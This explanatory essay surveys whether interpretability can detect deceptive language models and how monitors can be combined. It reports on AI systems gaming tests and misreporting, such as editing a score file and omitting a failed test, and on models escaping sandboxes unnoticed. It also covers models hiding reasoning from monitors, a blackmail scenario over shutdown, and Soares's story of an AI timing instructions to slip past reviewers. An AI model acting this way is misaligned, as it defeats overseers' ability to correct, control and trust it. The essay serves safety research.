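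Angelou and Smith wrote that they expected even many more interpretability results would not produce a reliable deception detector. After commenters pushed back, Smith conceded that this was possibly "a bit over-confident". Smith said they had mainly been thinking of attempts to find a single deception circuit or representation, and perhaps should have given more weight to the possibility that a simple correspondence between levels exists for deception in particular. A linear probe trained on examples of some undesirable behaviour might work without a general theory of how the levels connect, though whoever labels the examples still has to decide what counts as lying.

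One commenter argued that researchers could make progress on particular mental states without a general theory, and Smith agreed. Angelou was more worried that, even if every safety-relevant state has a simple correspondence to something in the network, researchers might not find it before some system can carry out a deceptive plan.

Other sciences routinely connect levels of description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and that neither account is the only real one. They see no reason to expect a single true decomposition of a network, and think the best level depends on researchers' goals. This makes the gap look less mysterious, but researchers still have to find the level at which deception shows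 up.

### Does a deceiver need to represent the truth?

Even if deception has no single feature, it might have components that researchers could find. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent that deceives must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. It also seems to need some idea of what its audience believes. Angelou and Smith similarly propose studying the abilities that strategic deception probably requires, including modelling the world, oneself and the user.

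One of their commenters proposed a plan based on this. If models represent facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a simple way, researchers could detect when a model believes one thing and outputs the opposite. They would then catch every intentional lie, and if they found none, they could be confident that the model wasn't strategically deceiving anyone.

Smith doubted several steps in detecting deception by comparing a model's beliefs with what it says. A model may store facts about capitals simply, but it might have to work out on the spot whether a safeguard is adequate. The detector would also have to determine which belief corresponds to the model's statement. And a model could bullshit, saying what it predicts someone wants to hear without tracking whether it's true, in which case there would be no contradicted belief to find. Similarly, a model could deceive by omission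 without contradicting anything it believes.

Williams and colleagues cite the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that stored information counts as a belief only if the system uses it in ways that fit its content. A probe might detect whether a sentence is true from activations that don't affect the model's output.

So the reply works best for deliberate lies about settled facts. Even then, finding the representations a lie requires doesn't show that a model is deceptive, because an honest model needs them too. For example, a good teacher has to know both the right answer and what the student wrongly believes.

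### Deceptiveness from useful habits

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". If deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts may end up using it.

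Soares illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that designs biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training blocks it from thinking about that. It treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle and looks for patterns in them, but its thoughts stall just as it starts to find some.

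A monitoring process, whose job is to get stalled work moving, then restates the problem as an abstract graph. The nodes represent the operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check. The AI already uses such graphs for strategy games and network routing, so nothing blocks it from searching this one. The solution it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long instructions after a dozen or so short ones. The AI has worked out how to get past the operators without having a thought that it was trained to recognise as deceptive.

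Every habit in the story is useful elsewhere. If developers trained an AI never to look at a problem from another angle, it would become much less capable. They might also get no warning of deception, because the AI could practise each habit on harmless problems for a long time before it first combined them to mislead someone.

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and it isn't evidence that any model works this way. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the AI would turn to a graph instead of something more mundane, and Soares thought the question was fair. The essay mainly argues against the hope that developers can simply train AIs not to deceive. It is a stronger objection to a detector that watches for one kind of deceptive thought than to decomposition in general, because someone who could read the graph would see that the plan depended on how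 carefully each operator checks.

Soares thinks the problem can be solved in at least two ways. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would never serve, or they could make sure that the AI never combines its habits of thought into deception. The second would require a deep understanding of the AI's patterns of thought and how it recombines them. This is close to what supporters of decomposition want, though it involves much more than a list of features.

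Something similar happened in a much simpler system. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a response to Soares, recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried in 2000 to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there, and start again once released. This made the test results misleading, although the organisms had no intentions. But some mechanism in them responded to the test environment, and a person studying how they worked might have found it.

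### A short summary that leaves out a failed test

An invented coding assistant makes the disagreement more concrete. It has finished a program, one of the program's tests has failed, and it is writing a summary for its user. Three features are active, each at strength 0 or 1:

- t: a test failed
- a: the reader will see only the summary
- b: the summary should be short

The summary omits the failure, so the reader assumes everything passed. As in the earlier example with p, q and r, each feature is harmless by itself, and a reviewer should approve all three.

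Whether the assistant is deceptive depends on how it uses them. Suppose it calculates a score for mentioning the failure, and mentions it if the score is above zero. Here are three possible rules:

- careless: score = t(1 − 2b)
- concealing: score = t(1 − 2a)
- candid: score = t(1 − 2b + 2a)

The careless assistant drops the failure to save space. The concealing one drops it when the reader has no other way to find out. The candid one also saves space, but makes an exception when the reader depends on the summary. With t = 1, they behave as follows:

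| Situation | Careless | Concealing | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary, reader sees nothing else | omits | omits | mentions |
| Short summary, reader also sees the test log | omits | mentions | omits |
| Long summary, reader sees nothing else | mentions | omits | mentions |
| Long summary, reader also sees the test log | mentions | mentions | mentions |

In the original situation, the careless and concealing assistants have the same features active and write the same summary. They differ under counterfactual tests. If the length limit stays but the assistant is told that the reader will also see the test log, the concealing assistant mentions the failure and the careless one still leaves it out. If the length limit is lifted instead, the careless assistant mentions the failure and the concealing one leaves it out.

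Even the concealing assistant may have no intention to deceive. Its training might have rewarded clean summaries whenever nobody could check them, so that it now omits failures by reflex. An example from Smith and colleagues suggests how to investigate this. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, researchers could tell the assistant that the reader already knows about the failure but will still see only the summary. An assistant acting by reflex would still omit the failure, whereas one trying to keep the reader ignorant would no longer have a reason to.

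Smith and colleagues discuss a real experiment that raised the same difficulty. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided on them. The training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that telling the two apart would take further investigation.

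Counterfactual tests also have a weakness, because changing a prompt can change more than the researcher intended. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its answers shouldn't be called lies. In other scenarios, designed to measure honesty, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its own identity. An assistant told about a test log might likewise conclude that it's in a test or a story, and mention the failure for that reason.

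### What circuits and interventions can add

The three assistants have the same features and differ only in how these connect to the score. The feature for "the reader will see only the summary" has no effect on the careless assistant's score, lowers the concealing one's, and raises the candid one's. The length feature lowers the careless and candid assistants' scores but has no effect on the concealing one's. A circuit would include these connections, which a list of features leaves out. So the objection that deception can't be found by examining a network's components doesn't hold for this example if the connections count as components.

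*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the possibility that a network's representations have structure beyond a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures more complex than sets. Researchers might then need to know how features relate to one another within an activation, as well as how they connect across layers. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common, so finding the circuit behind one misleading summary might not help researchers recognise the next. If a tendency to mislead were fully tacit, it might have no compact circuit at all.

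When researchers do have a candidate circuit, they can test it by intervening. In the example, they could leave the prompt unchanged and hold the feature for "the reader will see only the summary" at zero. If the failure then appears in the summary, the feature was helping to suppress it. Because the prompt stays the same, the model is less likely to classify the situation as a test than if researchers had rewritten the prompt. Interventions can also show whether a model uses information that a probe has found. Levinstein and Herrmann require such use before they count a representation as a belief.

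*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes talking to a model while intervening on it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. Researchers would disable or amplify parts of a circuit and ask the model to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the interventions revealed. So far this is only a proposal, and a model could also give a wrong explanation because it has no access to its own workings.

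An intervention can show that a combination of features drives a behaviour on the inputs tested, but it can't by itself distinguish a reflex from a plan, because removing the feature would bring back the missing failure in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to change what the model represents about the reader's beliefs, assuming they can find where it represents them. This is a smaller version of Angelou and Smith's problem, since it concerns one belief in one circuit instead of deception in general.

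People would also have to decide which kinds of concealment are wrong. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One hides a model's ability to write malware when the model detects a regulator's inspection, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third declines to diagnose sharp chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A search for circuits that conceal what the model knows might flag all three, but only the one that fools the regulator is a clear case for removal.

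## The case for partial coverage as one safeguard among several

Someone can accept most of these objections and still want to decompose networks, because a method that exposes only some misleading circuits leaves less room for deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, argued for this position in 2025. He had previously believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now doubts that any current line of research, whether or not it studies model internals, will produce such safeguards for systems far more capable than people, but he still thinks interpretability is worth investing in.

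### Why a clean search proves little

An essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prompted Nanda's argument. The essay describes figuring out what models are thinking as "a task of overriding importance". Nanda agrees that the task matters but doubts that anyone will do it with high reliability, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

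Nanda gives several reasons. SAEs and similar tools make errors, and researchers can misread the features they find. Nobody has an independent record of what a network computes, so researchers judge their progress by proxies of varying quality. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and partly learned patterns alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner structure, but he isn't sure. Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways that interpretability tools can't decode.

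It is especially hard to show that deception is absent, because researchers who find no misleading circuit may have overlooked one. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model, or even 99.99%, would be enough. Nanda is therefore more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 models in 1,000 conceal something, and an audit flags 60 of them along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. A flag then raises the chance of concealment from 10% to 57%. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 conceal something, so passing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. That is a real improvement, but to lower the chance to 0.1%, the audit would have to miss fewer than one concealing model in a hundred. Measuring how many it misses would require testing it on models with real hidden deception that was already known to the testers.

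Nanda thinks people who favour interpretability often apply this kind of scrutiny only to its rivals. They correctly point out that a deceptive model can tell its testers what they want to hear, but assume that examining its internals has no equally serious problems. Methods that use only inputs and outputs can also be more sophisticated than simply asking the model. Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, or question many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. Nanda doesn't expect these methods to be highly reliable either, since models can already recognise some tests, but he doesn't think their problems are clearly harder to solve than those of interpretability.

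He makes an exception for research done by AI. He says he can't predict what a data centre would find if it could do the equivalent of thousands of years of expert interpretability work.

### A good average and a bad worst case

Olah objected that testing shows how a model behaves on average, whereas safety depends on the worst case. Suppose a model misleads people on one input in a million. A developer who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use the model a billion times, it misleads them about a thousand times.

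More testing helps, but slowly. After n random tests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't recognise them.

Decomposition doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because researchers usually measure its errors as averages too. Suppose an SAE normally fails to reproduce 10% of the variance in a model's activations. On one input in 100,000, the model runs a deceptive computation and the SAE reproduces none of the variance. If every input counts equally, the average error rises from 10% to about 10.0009%, which is too small a change for anyone looking at the average to notice.

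The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for one to occur. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would detect structure as it forms during a model's training and use it to improve an estimator. The estimator would work from the model's computation instead of from samples of its behaviour. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, it would estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to reduce that quantity.

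If this worked, it could estimate how likely a failure is even if no test had ever produced it. The estimate would still be an average over the inputs that somebody had described, so it could be falsely reassuring if the description left out the dangerous situation. Winer presents the whole sequence as a hope, and several of the parts it needs don't exist yet.

### Combining imperfect monitors

If no single method is reliable, a developer can use several. Suppose three monitors watch an AI agent, and an alarm from any of them brings in a person. One reads the agent's activations and misses 20% of deceptive actions. Another reads its written reasoning and misses 30%. The third checks what it does and misses 10%. If they miss cases independently of one another, the share of deceptive actions that gets past all three is

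0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

or 0.6%. The best of the three would let through 10% by itself.

However, independence is a strong assumption. If the other two monitors also miss every action that the action monitor misses, they add nothing, and the combined miss rate is 10%. Suppose instead that only 5% of deceptive actions are subtle enough to fool all three monitors, and that the misses are independent for the rest. The combined rate is then about 5.2%, nearly nine times the figure for full independence, even if each monitor's overall miss rate is unchanged.

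An internal monitor can be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the other safeguards. According to Nanda, it needs to carry some signal and tend to fail on different cases than they do. A monitor that reads activations could plausibly meet this condition because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But developers can't assume that it does, and the rare, careful deception that worries them most is also the kind most likely to fool every safeguard at once.

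More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each of the three independently flags 1% of honest actions by mistake, together they flag about 3%, or 30,000 in every million.

To save money, Nanda suggests running cheap probes on everything and using a more expensive check only when a probe raises an alarm. The pair then catches a deceptive action only if both flag it, because the expensive check never sees what the probe missed. If the probe misses 20% of deceptive actions and the second check misses 10% of those that reach it, the pair misses 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), which is worse than either alone. The probe therefore has to miss very little, even if it raises many false alarms.

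### Models are writing less of their reasoning down

Of these three monitors, the one that reads written reasoning has been getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release, explains that developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

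One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI's researchers tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the model's text would miss this unwritten reasoning.

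The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This result shows what models can do when instructed, but the researchers give no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Monitoring models' actions has also become less dependable. In another experiment, the researchers had models try to escape a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.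 The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These changes make internal monitoring more valuable. Suppose that, among the invented monitors, the one that reads written reasoning comes to miss 90% of deceptive actions instead of 30%, and that the misses are independent. Without the activation monitor, the combined miss rate rises from 3% to 9%. With it, the rate rises from 0.6% to 1.8%. Of every hundred deceptive actions, the activation monitor used to stop 2.4 that the other monitors missed, and now it stops 7.2. This assumes that it works as well on silent reasoning as it did before, which researchers would have to check for each new model.

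### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It now measures its progress by whether it solves those problems.

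The team was disappointed by how little ambitious work had achieved, its own included. It lists several obstacles:

- Superposition can spread a feature across layers.
- The errors of SAEs and similar dictionaries show no sign of going away.
- Networks repair themselves when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret.
- Agents that use tools over many steps run much more complicated procedures than a model that answers one question.

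Models designed to be easier to interpret, such as those trained with most of their weights set to zero, have brought some progress, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough to replace frontier models.

The team also thinks it spent much of 2024 measuring the wrong thing. It built SAEs that reproduced activations more accurately with the same number of active features, without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. Perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where some disappointing results led it to give SAEs lower priority.

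Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic, whose usual alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space that represented being tested, then subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the same example.

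The researchers found misbehaviour that the tests had missed, even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. SAEs, despite years of work on them, did no better than the direction from one pair of prompts. But the result is less clear than the two percentages suggest, because *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that subtracting a direction can have side effects, and that it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

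Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted its focus from fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies that describe models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Anthropic's reasons are mostly about the models, while DeepMind's were mostly about the limits of its methods. Anthropic's team expects monitoring of outputs and written reasoning to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People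 investigating such incidents often need to know what a model was representing when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from a transcript.

### The case for continuing to seek full understanding

Some critics of the change object to choosing research by its expected payoff. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance, and that scientists make such discoveries by following their curiosity. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

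*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods for studying a model's internals start at a disadvantage when they compete on practical tasks with prompting the model or reading its answers, because they take more work. It predicts that researchers will keep the methods that do well on the task, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result. It criticises tools that describe activations in words for failing at both, since they can describe thoughts the model never had and nobody can trace which part of the activations led to the description.

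If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could also, in principle, run only that part and discard the rest. This would remove any deceptive circuit in the unexamined 0.1% without anyone having to find it first, which a search for deception can't do.

Nanda accepts this in principle but questions what "understood" would mean. An SAE's reconstruction preserves the exact strength of every feature, and those strengths could carry information missing from the features' labels. Thousands of small heuristics might each make sense but do something unexpected together. He also thinks a superintelligent system might be able to hide something harmful in a description that people believed they understood.

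The DeepMind team calls work on full understanding one bet among several, and wants people to judge it by what it achieves on real tasks. Nanda himself sounds more pessimistic in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Wiblin says in his introduction that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 revealed one hidden tendency but left almost everything else in the model unexamined, so even a hundred similar successes wouldn't show how much was left to find. Complete understanding could show that, but it may come too late to help with the models companies are releasing now.

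### A small space for unspoken reasoning

Partial coverage would be much more useful if researchers could read the part of a model where it makes plans. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published evidence for something like this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious systems, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace that those systems can read.

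The researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts with a simple question about a residual-stream vector h at some layer and token. If someone nudged each number in h slightly, how would the numbers after the final layer change? The Jacobian is the table of answers, with one entry for each pair of numbers. The researchers calculated it on 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text and averaged over the prompts, over the token t where the nudge happens, and over t and every later token t′ where it could have an effect:

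J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read a particular vector h, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the resulting list are those that h makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In effect, the lens replaces the remaining layers with a single fixed matrix.

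Averaging over prompts distinguishes directions that generally make a word more likely from those that do so only in a specific context. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts tells the model to answer "spider" if a number is even. Strengthening the direction for "even" might raise the score for "spider" by 2 on that prompt but have no effect on the other 999, so the average increase would be 0.002. Strengthening a direction that represents spiders might raise the score by 0.3 on average, because it makes the word more likely in many contexts. The lens would therefore associate "spider" with the spider direction.

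Each word in the vocabulary now has a direction at each layer. There are more words than dimensions, so these directions overlap, as features do in superposition, and almost any vector could be written as a combination of them in many ways. The researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be written as a sum of only a few of these directions, each with a positive coefficient. The limit on how many directions to allow is somewhat arbitrary. The result resembles an SAE whose features are each already labeled with a word.

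Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) puts the J-space's share of the model's internal activity at under 10%, with only a few dozen concepts present at once. The decomposition therefore leaves more than 90% of that activity in the remainder.

The small part matters a lot for some tasks. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another experiment, they asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. At least four different computations therefore used the same representation of the country.

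The researchers also asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The text it wrote had no trace of the arithmetic, but the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

Removing the most active contents of the J-space at every point in a text left Claude able to write fluently, classify the sentiment of passages and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on problems with several steps dropped to near zero, and it summarised and wrote rhymes worse than a much smaller intact model. The removed contents made up less than a tenth of the activity, so the size of a remainder is a poor guide to its importance.

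Some of the examples involve deception directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". A model trained to sabotage code had "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in its J-space at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, even when the answers looked unremarkable. No such words appeared in the J-space of an unmodified model.

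Sonnet 4.5 provides a third case. In a staged scenario, it had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When those patterns and related ones were turned off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. As with the earlier subtraction experiment, turning off patterns may have had other effects, but it revealed a possible behaviour that the ordinary test had missed.

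### Does deliberate deception have to pass through the J-space?

These results suggest that deliberate deception may have to pass through Claude's J-space, where people could read it. Claude seems to need its J-space for reasoning in several steps, and deliberate deception takes several steps because the model has to represent what is true, work out what the other person believes, and find something to say that will mislead them. If so, monitors for this kind of deception could concentrate on a few dozen words at a time and ignore most of the model.

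Some deceptions don't take several steps, however. Claude can still recall simple facts with its J-space removed, and falsely reporting that a test passed may be no harder. The removal experiment measured performance on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show which lies a model could still tell.

With enough practice, a model could also deceive without using the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It did this without relying on the J-space, presumably because training had given it so much practice at continuing text. A model that had often gained from misleading people during training might learn to do so just as automatically, like the model that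 learned to describe some loan applicants more harshly.

The lens also has only partial coverage. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a phrase like "plausible deniability". Extensions can find some longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readings are mostly noise. The averaging that makes it useful might also hide a secret that affects the model's words only after a rare trigger, since the 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably not include that trigger.

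Even a correct reading can be hard to interpret, because a list of words doesn't show how the words are related. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the executive's affair, its J-space contained "blackmail", but the model didn't blackmail anyone. The word could have stood for a plan, a temptation, or the recognition that someone was tempting it. Templeton and colleagues warned similarly that having features for a kind of deception is different from engaging in it.

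The inference is strongest for a plan that is new to the model, takes several steps and involves concepts with common one-word names. A monitor that catches such plans would be valuable, particularly as models write down less of their reasoning, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the other nine tenths of the activity.

Training can also change what the J-space contains. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they were affecting its behaviour. However, training against an internal monitor can stop the monitor from detecting a behaviour without eliminating the behaviour itself.

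## How much of a network's computation decomposition leaves unexplained

Claude's J-space leaves out more than 90% of the model's internal activity, while a good SAE may leave out less than 10%. The smaller figure is reassuring only if it measures something that matters and the model does nothing important with the activity left out.

### Three measures of completeness

Variance explained compares the size of the remainder with how much the activations vary. If x is an activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄ is the average activation, then

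variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

This measure gives the most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not they affect the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an SAE that used 593 features on a cluster around one such direction. The output barely changed when researchers replaced the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs at every token after the first. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's output, used only two features there.

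Loss recovered is about the output. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x at one layer and see how much the loss rises. They then compare this with the rise when they replace x with zeros:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Setting a whole layer to zero usually ruins a model, so a mediocre reconstruction can look excellent by comparison. If the original loss is 2.5, the loss with the SAE is 2.6, and the loss with zeros is 12.5, the SAE recovers 99% of the loss. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, so their scores aren't comparable to those that use zeros.

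Converting the same rise in loss into equivalent training compute makes it easier to interpret. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, and the relationship is fairly regular, so researchers can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model only as good as the one with the SAE inserted. If loss falls by 0.1 whenever compute increases tenfold, the SAE that recovered 99% of the loss has made the model perform like one trained with a tenth of the compute. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the curve relating loss to compute, and it doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

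All three measures are averages, so they can hide rare failures.

### One direction can hide the rest

Variance explained can also be high because of a single direction. In many language models, a few values in the residual stream are enormous at a few token positions. These massive activations draw attention to particular tokens, often the first, largely regardless of what the text is about.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and allowing at most 64 active features per token. For each model, they found the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. It accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They call the variance in all other directions content variance.

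If w is PC1's share of the variance and u is the fraction that the SAE leaves unexplained, then

u_total = w · u_PC1 + (1 − w) · u_content

The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the term with u_PC1 is close to zero. This gives

u_content ≈ u_total / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, w was 0.99888 and u_total was 0.00037:

u_content ≈ 0.00037 / 0.00112 ≈ 0.33

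The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. Across the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report this comparison, the unexplained share of content variance ranged from 11% to 33%.

The remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained content variance from 33% to 22%, and the increase in the model's loss from inserting the SAE fell by 44%. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs had wasted about 63 of their 64 active features on directions that partly overlapped with PC1. In the other eight models, the remedy reduced content error by less than 5%, so most of the gap remained.

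Not all SAEs have this problem. In several widely used public collections, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the unexplained fraction of content variance was only 2% to 5% higher than that of total variance. In Qwen Scope, it was typically about 99 times as high, but the two fractions nearly matched once Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations that were abnormally large. A figure for variance explained therefore means little unless the researchers say how they handled those activations.

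### Larger dictionaries struggle with the same text

A large remainder would matter less if bigger dictionaries steadily filled it in. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, models from Google and Meta. They looked for a pattern in the remainder, e = x − x̂, by finding the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to e. This splits the remainder into two pieces:

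e = Bx + (e − Bx)

Bx is called the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error. B predicted about half of the remainder, though this varied between 15% and 72% depending on the SAE. It would have predicted almost nothing if the SAE's mistakes were random noise. A similar method predicted the remainder's size even better, typically capturing more than 70% of its variation from token to token.

We can predict the remainder using B without understanding it, because B is a large table of unlabeled numbers. But the result suggests that the SAEs consistently missed whole groups of directions. Some of these were probably features that a larger dictionary would learn, because the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew.

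The nonlinear error, by contrast, stayed about the same size across a wide range of dictionary sizes in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell slightly. A slower and more accurate way of choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but had almost no effect on the nonlinear part. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed its target less accurately than one trained on the linear error, and its features were harder to interpret. Some of what SAEs leave unexplained may therefore not be a sparse sum of directions, in which case a larger dictionary won't capture it.

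They also found that multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by one fixed number predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well. If a small SAE leaves 10% unexplained on an ordinary token and 50% on a difficult one, a larger SAE with errors 0.8 times as big would leave 8% and 40%. The larger SAE does better on both, but it still explains the difficult token far less well than the small SAE explained the ordinary one.

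If different dictionaries fail on the same tokens, further decomposition is less likely to shrink the unexplained remainder evenly. Two dictionaries that each failed on a random tenth of tokens would both fail on only about one token in a hundred, but if they fail on the same tenth, the second doesn't help with the tokens the first explains poorly. Nobody has shown that deceptive computation tends to occur on these difficult tokens. If it does, it could remain poorly explained even as the average across all tokens improves.

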